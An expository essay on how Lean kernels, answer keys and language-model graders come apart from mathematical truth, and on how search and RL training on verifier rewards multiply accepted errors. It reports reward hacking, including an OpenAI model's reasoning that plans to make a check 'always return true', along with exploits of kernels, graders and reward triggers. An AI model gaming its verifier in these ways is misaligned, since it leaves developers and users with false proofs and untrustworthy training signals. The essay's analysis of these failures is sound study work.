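# How proof checkers, graders and rewards come apart from mathematical truth

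## Truth, proof and acceptance

A mathematical proof is an argument that reaches a theorem by logical steps from axioms, which are statements mathematicians assume without proof. Somebody has to check whether a proposed proof is correct. Journals send it to referees, and examiners mark it. Mathematicians can also write the argument as computer code and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. Most people rely on the verdict of these checks because they will never work through the argument themselves.

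The verdict can be wrong, and wrong verdicts are more common when somebody searches for whatever wins a favourable one. AI systems now run such searches on a very large scale. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together. According to a post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), 290 of the results came with code for the proof assistant Lean, and three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

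### Four things that usually coincide

In 1910 the German mathematician Max Dehn published an argument for what is now called Dehn's lemma, a statement about discs in three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians accepted the argument and used the lemma in their own work. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in the argument, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos finally proved the lemma in 1957. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, by the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli (2020), uses the case to show that diligent experts can all make the same mistake.

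Dehn's lemma was already true in 1910, because its truth depends on the spaces and discs it concerns, not on what anyone knows about them. It was also provable, meaning that a proof from the usual axioms existed. Dehn's text did not prove it, but mathematicians accepted the text as a proof for nineteen years.

Truth and provability are properties of a statement, while validity is a property of a particular text. Provability is always relative to some axioms. A proof is valid if every step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps, and if it ends in the intended theorem, which is the claim people wanted proved. Acceptance is a positive verdict from a checker, which may be a program, an answer key, a language model or a person. An accepted error is a submission that gets this verdict but is neither a valid proof nor a correct answer.

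De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proofs" for arguments that look like proofs to the relevant experts. Some of these are not proofs. A mathematician can also write a valid proof that nobody, including the author, recognises as one, which wastes good work but doesn't spread a false belief. A theorem can be true even when its accepted proof contains an error. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses several flawed proofs that mathematicians could repair because the plan behind them was robust. Dehn's lemma also turned out to be true, though the first sound proof came 47 years after the original flawed one.

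### Why truth and provability differ

Provability is defined only relative to fixed axioms and rules. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a finite list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier entries, *A* and "if *A* then *B*". The axioms and rules together make up a formal system. The standard one for mathematics is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

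Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable, so no such system proves every truth about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sketches the proof for such a system *F*. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence *G* for which *F* proves that *G* holds exactly when no number encodes a proof of *G* in *F*. If *F* proved *G*, some number would encode the proof, *F* could confirm this by calculation, and *F* would also prove the negation of *G*. A consistent system cannot prove both, so *F* does not prove *G*. This means that no number encodes a proof of *G* in *F*, which is the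 condition under which *G* holds, so *G* is true.

Readers often take the theorem to mean that some truths lie beyond all proof. It has no such consequence, because unprovability is relative to *F*. Add *G* to the axioms and the larger system proves *G* in one line, though it then has an unprovable sentence of its own. (By Gödel's second theorem such a system cannot prove its own consistency either, so confidence in the axioms has to come from elsewhere.)

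ZFC is more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, and hardly any of the trouble with proof checkers and graders comes from incompleteness, that is, from sentences like *G*. The more important fact is that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any finite list of formulas is a proof in *F*, but no mechanical procedure can decide the truth of every arithmetical statement. A checker can therefore test for validity in a way that it cannot test for truth. Nothing of value is lost, since a valid argument from true axioms has a true conclusion, and people want more from a proof than a correct guess.

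Validity is harder to define for proofs in ordinary prose. Nesterov remarks that no mathematician seems ever to have submitted an article that strictly follows Hilbert's definition. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane proposed a looser standard, under which a proof is rigorous if someone *could* write it out as a chain of inferences from the ZFC axioms. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, objects that even this is too strict, because the proofs in journals differ so much from formal ones. Jeremy Avigad, whom De Toffoli quotes with approval, connects the two more loosely. On his view, someone can turn a correct informal proof into a formal derivation with enough work, and judging the proof correct amounts to judging that such a derivation exists. De Toffoli also allows a proof to contain small errors that any expert could fix, since otherwise much of contemporary mathematics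 would not meet the standard.

### How Lean checks a proof

Proof assistants go back several decades and include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (until recently called Coq). The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A complete theorem in Lean can be as short as this:

```
theorem four :
    2 + 2 = 4 := by
  decide
```

The name `four` is arbitrary. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof is everything after `:=`. Here the proof is a single instruction, `decide`, which is a tactic. Tactics are small programs that construct proofs so that the user doesn't have to write them out.

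What the user types leaves out details needed to check it, such as which kind of numbers 2 and 4 are and which addition the plus sign means. A part of Lean called the elaborator fills these in (here it chooses the natural numbers), runs the tactic, and writes out the statement and the proof in full in a much simpler core language. In that language, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives the object for the theorem above as `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. This means that a procedure for comparing numbers returns "true" on this equation, so the equation holds.

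The kernel, a small program, then checks whether the object has the type in question. In this example, it runs the comparison again itself. If somebody changes the 4 to a 5, Lean will still read `2 + 2 = 5` as a statement, but `decide` will fail, and a correct kernel will reject any other attempted proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns beginners that defining and naming a false statement is easy and proves nothing.

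The elaborator and the tactics are large, and users can extend them at will. The kernel can stay very small because the core language is simple, as The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains. A faulty tactic will at worst produce an object that the kernel rejects. This division of labour is meant to limit the size of the trusted base, which is programmers' term for everything that has to be right for acceptance to imply validity. In an online discussion among Lean users, Nowak, Bailey and Böving (2025) discussed whether the elaborator belongs to the trusted base. For proofs it does not, since the kernel checks its output. But the elaborator also translates the *statement*, and if it mistranslates that, the kernel will check a proof of something else.

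Lean also lets users leave a proof unfinished by writing `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning and records the gap as an extra axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists all the axioms behind a theorem, and a finished proof should show at most three standard ones. Lean's logic, including these three axioms, is a type theory. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had shown that it is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added, infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, strengthened this result by showing that a statement about numbers and sets of numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that enlarged set theory. Someone who trusts the enlarged set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic, at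 least for statements of this kind.

Most formal proofs build on mathlib, Lean's shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it. Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its system had generated in 11 days. This is an example of autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Because nobody is going to read 13 million lines, confidence in such a proof rests on the software that accepted it, the few lines that state the theorem, and the definitions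 those lines use.

### Checks without a kernel

Most mathematics, whether from people or from AI systems, is never checked by a proof checker's kernel. The easiest check to run is answer matching, in which a program compares the number or formula on the last line of a submission with an answer key. The program does not check the argument above that line. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, so answer matching accepts it even though the method is invalid.

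Problems that ask for a proof have no such last line, so a grader reads the text and marks it, usually with a scheme that assigns points to particular steps. The grader may be a person or, increasingly, a language model. Acceptance means a mark above some threshold. A journal referee does something similar without a scheme, reading for the ideas and checking the steps that look risky but passing over the routine ones. Such a verdict can fall short of certainty. Thomas Hales proposed his original, partly computer-based proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, and twelve referees worked on it. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005 although, as De Toffoli reports, the referees were only 99 per cent sure that it was valid. The formal version settled the matter in 2017.

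### When the check becomes the target

Each of these verdicts is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for the validity that people want. The general problem with such stand-ins is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary economics. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once it is used "for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he meant the targets that central banks were then setting for the money supply, and he later described the line as a "throwaway remark". The best-known version comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes her on examination results: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

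Maximizing a proxy does not always make the true goal worse off. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, uses a small model to show when it does. Suppose a planner values the sum of two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative, that resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and that only *x* is easy to measure. If the planner pushes *x* as high as it will go, *y* drops to zero and the total is about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the planner started from *x* = *y* = 3, where the total was 6, but a small gain from *x* = *y* = 2. In models of this type, where every good uses up resources, maximizing the proxy quite generally drives whatever the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. An answer key leaves out the whole argument, while a Lean kernel leaves out very little of the argument but does not check whether the statement is the intended one.

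AI systems come under this kind of pressure mainly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. For mathematics, the reward often comes from a verifier, which is any program or model that decides whether a submission is rewarded. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the verifier returns 1 for those it accepts and 0 for the others. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more probable, and repeats the process over many problems. This raises the probability of acceptance, which is the sum of the probabilities of an accepted valid proof and an accepted error. Because the reward is 1 in both cases, training can raise either probability. Raising the reward through its flaws, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero,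 2026) collects recent cases, most of them from programming. In one, the written reasoning of an OpenAI model in training includes a plan to "circumvent verify to always return true", that is, to make the check pass everything.

Repeated sampling can expose flaws in a verifier even without any training. The same model writes a hundred or ten thousand attempts at one problem, and the user gets only those the verifier accepts. If the verifier is perfect, one valid proof among ten thousand attempts is enough. But when the verifier is imperfect, each further attempt is another chance for an invalid proof to be accepted. On a problem that is too hard for the model, every accepted proof may be invalid.

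### Where acceptance can fail

The precautions needed when checking a proof depend on its source. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This need not imply bad intent, because a search that keeps whatever passes the checker can find a loophole by accident, but the same precautions are needed either way.

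The weakest part of a formal proof is often the statement being proved. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean should reject any attempted proof of a false statement, but it will accept a valid proof of a statement that is accidentally easier than the intended theorem. The code may also concern a different result. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

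A submission can also exploit the file around the proof. It can declare a convenient new axiom, redefine familiar notation so that the theorem only looks like the intended one, or run code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. Lean has a tool called comparator to counter this. It takes the statement from a separate trusted file, builds the submission in a sandbox and has several kernels check the result.

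The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it because of a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, one of them written in Lean itself with a machine-checked proof of its consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

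Outside proof assistants, an answer key can be wrong, and the check then accepts that wrong answer. Even when the key is correct, a bad argument passes if it reaches the right answer. A grader can overlook a gap or give credit for a confident sentence where a step is missing. If the grader is a language model that also supplies the reward in training, the model being trained can learn to produce whatever that grader marks highly.

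Readers of a proof, such as referees short of time or mathematicians who want to use the result, have to skip steps that look routine. They also rely on one another's checking, so a hundred people can believe a theorem whose proof only two have worked through. Readers can also misjudge what a verdict covers. Someone who hears that a paper "is checked in Lean" may assume that every claim in it is proved, when Lean's kernel has checked only the code.

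## How optimizing for acceptance multiplies accepted errors

A checker can judge almost every submission correctly, yet most of the submissions it accepts can be wrong. Whether this happens depends on how many of the submissions were valid and how hard somebody searched for ones that pass.

### Base rates

If a verifier accepts every valid proof and 0.5 per cent of invalid ones, and 1 per cent of 100,000 attempts are valid, it accepts the 1,000 valid proofs and about 495 of the 99,000 invalid ones. The error share, the fraction of accepted submissions that are invalid, is 495 out of 1,495, or about 33 per cent. On harder problems, perhaps only 0.01 per cent of attempts are valid. The same verifier then accepts 10 valid proofs and about 500 invalid ones, and the error share is about 98 per cent.

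In general, let *v* be the fraction of attempts that are valid, *τ* the verifier's acceptance rate for valid proofs and *f* its acceptance rate for invalid ones. Then

accepted errors : accepted valid proofs = *f*(1 − *v*) : *τv*

When *v* is 0.01 per cent, *f* would have to be about one in a million to bring the error share down to 1 per cent. This problem can easily go unnoticed in tests of verifiers. If half the proofs in a test set are valid, the verifier above has an error share of only 0.5 per cent.

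Base rates in research mathematics can be low. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and human experts then evaluated the results. The project classed 13 conjectures as addressed. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, leaving five apparently new solutions, or 0.7 per cent of the 700. The rate per attempt may have been even lower. Stronger models have higher base rates, but outsiders can seldom work them out because, as *OEIS Open* (2026) points out, reports of AI systems solving open problems do not disclose how many problems the systems tried.

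A low base rate does not always lead to accepted errors. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for writing proofs on open problems, reports that its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs and that experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. But the sample is too small to tell us much about *f*. If the other 197 candidates were all invalid, a verifier with *f* = 0.5 per cent would accept about one of them on average, and none 37 per cent of the time.

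Errors also accumulate when later arguments build on earlier ones. If 2 per cent of accepted lemmas are accepted errors, independently of each other, a proof that uses 50 of them has a 64 per cent chance of relying on at least one error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that a weak verifier ruins large runs of AI agents by letting false lemmas pile up in their shared store of results. It proposes aiming for a one-sided verifier, which rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the rejection rate for valid proofs below a small limit. By the ratio above, a stricter verifier that loses half of the valid proofs but cuts *f* tenfold improves the odds that an accepted proof is valid by a factor of five, though each accepted valid proof then takes about twice as many attempts.

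### What repeated attempts add

When a model cannot solve a problem, every accepted proof is an error. If each wrong proof has a probability *f* = 0.5 per cent of being accepted, the chance of at least one accepted error in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. In 1,000 attempts it is over 99 per cent.

If the model can solve the problem, valid proofs and accepted errors compete. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a user who receives one accepted response, chosen at random. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. After *N* attempts, the user has a correct response with probability

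(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is one minus the error share and does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. With the verifier above and a model that solves the problem in 1 per cent of attempts, the numbers are as follows.

| Attempts | Model has written a valid proof | User receives a valid proof | User receives an accepted error |
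|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 52% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 67% | 33% |

When the model makes only a few attempts, the verifier's mistakes make almost no difference. After a thousand attempts, the model has almost certainly written a valid proof, but the user receives an invalid one a third of the time.

When problems vary in difficulty, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts per problem. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of proving each of 500 problems and no chance of proving another 500, and the user keeps the first accepted proof of each. One attempt per problem yields about 50 valid proofs and 5 wrong ones, so 9 per cent are wrong. With 200 attempts per problem, there are about 478 valid proofs and 338 wrong ones, so 41 per cent are wrong. The share rises because the model solves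 nearly all the solvable problems early, and most later acceptances come from problems it cannot solve.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming tasks. Models resampled until a program passed a short set of tests, and the researchers then ran a much longer set to find the programs that had passed wrongly. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by a strong model even with unlimited resampling. When the researchers also penalized each accepted error, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. The paper treats proof checkers as verifiers that never accept errors, which is reasonable for the formal statement but not for the intended theorem.

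These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they rarely are. A verifier with *f* = 0.5 per cent could accept every wrong proof on one problem in 200 and none on the others. In that case, 200 attempts would produce an accepted error on only 0.5 per cent of the unsolvable problems, instead of 63 per cent. Real verifiers fall between these two extremes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers get past at least six of eight language-model judges.

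Asking for more opinions may not fix shared errors like these. Suppose that 1 per cent of invalid proofs are deceptive and fool a judge 60 per cent of the time, that the rest never do, and that the judge accepts a valid proof 90 per cent of the time. With a single verdict, the judge accepts 0.6 per cent of invalid proofs. With a majority vote over a very large number of verdicts, it accepts all the deceptive ones, so the false acceptance rate *f* rises by two thirds, while the true acceptance rate *τ* rises by only a ninth. Iyengar proves that repeated judging lowers the eventual success rate exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges in his data met this condition on MATH-500, but not on a set of science questions.

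### Four ways a proxy fails

So far we have treated *f* as a constant. In practice a search can change it, and how it does so depends on why the proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a grader's mark is the true quality of a proof plus a random error, then choosing the proof with the highest mark also selects for a large error. Where quality and error are both normally distributed with equal spread, a proof that scores four marks above average is expected to be only two marks better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the easiest Goodhart effect to allow for, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, because anyone who knows the error rate can discount the verdict by Bayes' rule, as in the base-rate calculation.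 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether heavy optimization is useless or actively harmful depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. If a grader gives full marks to nonsense once in 5,000 attempts, a search through 10,000 attempts will probably find some.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches cases unlike those where the measure was seen to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, a grader may do well on students' proofs because the wrong ones tend to be visibly confused. A strong model's wrong proofs are fluent, so the grader's record on students doesn't apply to them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that judged answers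 without a reference solution. It rejected 68 per cent of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger model.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that is only indirectly linked to the goal. Careful mathematicians define their notation and try small cases first, and their proofs are also more often valid. A model that learns to add definitions and small cases may get better marks without its arguments improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the similar example of answer length, which can correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In a training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a reward model marked each step of the reasoning, and 43 per cent of the gain in reward vanished once the responses were reworded.

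The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second party who has their own goal and knows the measure. Someone who wants credit for a famous theorem might look for a bug in Lean's kernel instead of a proof. An incentive can also create the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, perhaps only a legend, that people in India began breeding cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak for adversarial strategies but expected this to change. The OpenAI model that planned to make its check pass everything shows that it has.

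Discounting by a known error rate works only for the first mechanism. In the other three, the search changes *f*, so a value of *f* measured before the search can be far too low.

### How hard a search pushes

The simplest search is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how much optimization this applies by comparing the distribution of kept responses with the model's original distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, and average this over the kept responses. OpenAI, in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, gives the result for best-of-*n* as

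log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. To derive it, rank all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank *u* of a single response is then uniformly distributed, with density 1, while the highest of *n* has density *nu*^(*n*−1). The divergence is therefore the average of log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u* over the kept responses. Among these the average of log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

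Best-of-*n* applies optimization pressure slowly because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. The divergence is 4.3 nats at *n* = 200, and reaching 10 nats takes an *n* of about 60,000. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general the formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. A pass/fail verifier constantly produces ties. If it accepts a fraction *s* of responses, the divergence cannot exceed −log *s* (4.2 nats in the table's example), because once the search has found an accepted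 proof, further attempts cannot score higher.

A grader that scores on a fine scale has no such ceiling. More search keeps finding responses with higher scores, and Iyengar shows that the success rate then approaches the fraction of correct responses among those with the highest scores. This fraction can be higher or lower than the average over accepted responses. It will be lower if some trick earns a higher score than any genuine proof.

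Sampling more responses from a model and keeping those a pass/fail verifier accepts doesn't change the share of accepted responses to a problem that are errors, but training the model can. If a third of the accepted responses are errors at the start, about a third will be errors however many are sampled.

### When a reward can be hacked

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible responses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the average true reward *J*₁ of each policy with its average proxy reward *J*₂. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

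*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. But if the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every day, but is worse for the owner.

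Their first theorem generalizes this. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards is constant. In proof checking, suppose a model can freely shift its probabilities of writing valid proofs, accepted errors and rejected attempts. If it moves 1 percentage point from valid proofs and 2 from rejected attempts to accepted errors, acceptance rises by 2 points while validity falls by 1. A single accepted error that the model can produce is therefore enough to make a verifier hackable.

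A second theorem is more hopeful, because it shows that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on a single line. But a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the first theorem fits better.

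A pair of rewards can be hackable without being hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because a pair can count as hackable due to complex behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover. But *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that optimizing a proxy beyond some critical point often lowered the true reward in a wide range of simulated environments.

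### When training favours accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which training moves towards accepted errors. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is the usual name for training on a verifier's verdicts.

They divide responses into correct responses (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected responses (*N*). If the model produces a correct response with probability *p*_G and an accepted error with probability *p*_H, the acceptance probability is *p* = *p*_G + *p*_H and the share of accepted responses that are errors is *q* = *p*_H/*p*. They model training as gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in whatever direction raises *p* fastest. As a result, *p* never falls, but *q* can rise or fall.

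The probability of a correct response is *p*(1 − *q*). Writing *p*′ and *q*′ for the rates at which *p* and *q* change, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − *q*)*p*′ − *pq*′

The first term is the gain in correctness from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as errors make up a larger share of accepted responses. By Proposition 3.1, training passes through two policies of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe, where the later one has higher reward and lower correctness, exactly when *pq*′ exceeds (1 − *q*)*p*′ at some moment. An increase in *q* alone is not enough, because if acceptance rises quickly, the model can produce more valid proofs even as the share of errors grows.

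Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for *q* to grow. For each group, let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This vector points in the direction of parameter change that raises the group's probability fastest. The error share grows if and only if

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if a model learns to lay out its proofs in complete, confident steps, this may help valid proofs pass but help bluffs even more. Leakage is negative if the model instead learns the mathematics, because this helps valid proofs more than bluffs.

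The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. At fixed gradients, this creates a feedback loop that only sufficiently negative leakage can stop.

### A case with three responses

The smallest example has one problem and three possible responses, one from each group. The model gives each response a number called a logit, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit (the softmax function). Here leakage is −1 and ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² is 2, so the condition becomes 2*q* − 1 > 0, and the error share grows only if it is already above one half. This is because training raises the logits of the two accepted responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the more probable one rises faster.

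Correctness need not fall immediately. In this example, the rates are

*p*′ = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²(1 − *q* + *q*²)

*q*′ = *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

and putting them into Proposition 3.1 shows that correctness falls when

*p* > (2 − *q*) / (2(1 − *q* + *q*²))

At *q* = 0.8, the threshold is an acceptance rate of 1.2/1.68, or about 71 per cent. At 50 per cent acceptance, correctness rises because it gains 0.021 per unit of training time from rising acceptance and loses 0.012 to the shift towards errors. At 80 per cent acceptance, the gain is only 0.009 and the loss is still 0.012, so correctness falls. While the rejected response is still common, both accepted responses can become more probable at its expense. Once it is rare, the accepted error grows at the expense of the correct response. With enough training from any *q* above one half, acceptance approaches 100 per cent and correctness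 approaches zero. From any *q* below one half, the probability of the accepted error approaches zero.

Combined with the base rates, this suggests that the same verifier can be safe for training on some problems and harmful on others. With *f* = 0.5 per cent, the error share starts at 33 per cent where 1 per cent of attempts are valid, which is below the threshold of one half, but at 98 per cent where 0.01 per cent are valid. A developer who moves a model on to harder problems without improving the verifier can cross that threshold without noticing, because the average reward rises in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can reliably tell the difference from the training record alone, and they propose a correction that uses audits.

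The threshold of exactly one half is specific to this small example. In simulations with many possible situations and shared parameters, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose when the initial error share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell when it was 0.5. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent of all its answers were correct.

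### What the model leaves out

The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real verifiers sometimes reject one, for instance when a valid proof exceeds a time limit. Correctness can then also fall because training moves the model away from correct responses that receive no reward. The condition for *q* to grow still holds among accepted responses.

The verifier, the set of problems and the labels also stay fixed in this analysis. In practice, developers patch loopholes and add tests during training, and they often change the mix of problems. Real training also takes finite steps based on samples instead of following an exact gradient, and it often penalizes moving far from the original model. Both growth conditions describe only the direction of change at one moment and don't guarantee that it will continue.

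Perhaps the most important assumption in this model is that the verifier's errors are repeatable, so a given accepted error earns the full reward every time, just as a valid proof does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the verifier errs at random regardless of what the response contains. An invalid response then earns *f* on average and a valid one earns *τ*. Learning goes in the right direction when *τ* is greater than *f*, stalls when they are equal, and reverses when *f* is greater, so a verifier with *f* = 0.5 per cent would be excellent by that standard.

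Experiments suggest that a verifier's errors do more harm when the model can find and repeat them. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and a model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without the flips. In another, on arithmetic tasks, a verifier that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 86 per cent to below 1 per cent. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the harm on its own.

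## When the formal statement is not the intended theorem

A correct kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file, not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the theorem it is supposed to express. The kernel can accept a flawless proof of one even if that proof doesn't establish the intended theorem.

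The harm depends on whether the formal statement is stronger or weaker than the intended theorem. A stronger statement implies the intended theorem, so making it too strong by accident does no harm once somebody has proved it. If the statement is too weak, Lean can accept a valid proof of it while the intended theorem remains open. The reverse holds for disproofs, because refuting a statement that is too strong doesn't show whether the intended theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, from the blog Xena, is too strong because it also covers zero, so refuting it does not refute Fermat's theorem.

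### How a statement goes wrong

Buzzard's version needs three more conditions:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
    n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Mathematicians often leave conditions such as "for large *N*" unstated because readers supply them. Many examples of formal statements that miss such conditions come from the collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. It contains 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. One problem concerns two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of *A* plus some member of *B* must be composite. The original problem is intended for large *N*, but the first Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer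 is trivially no.

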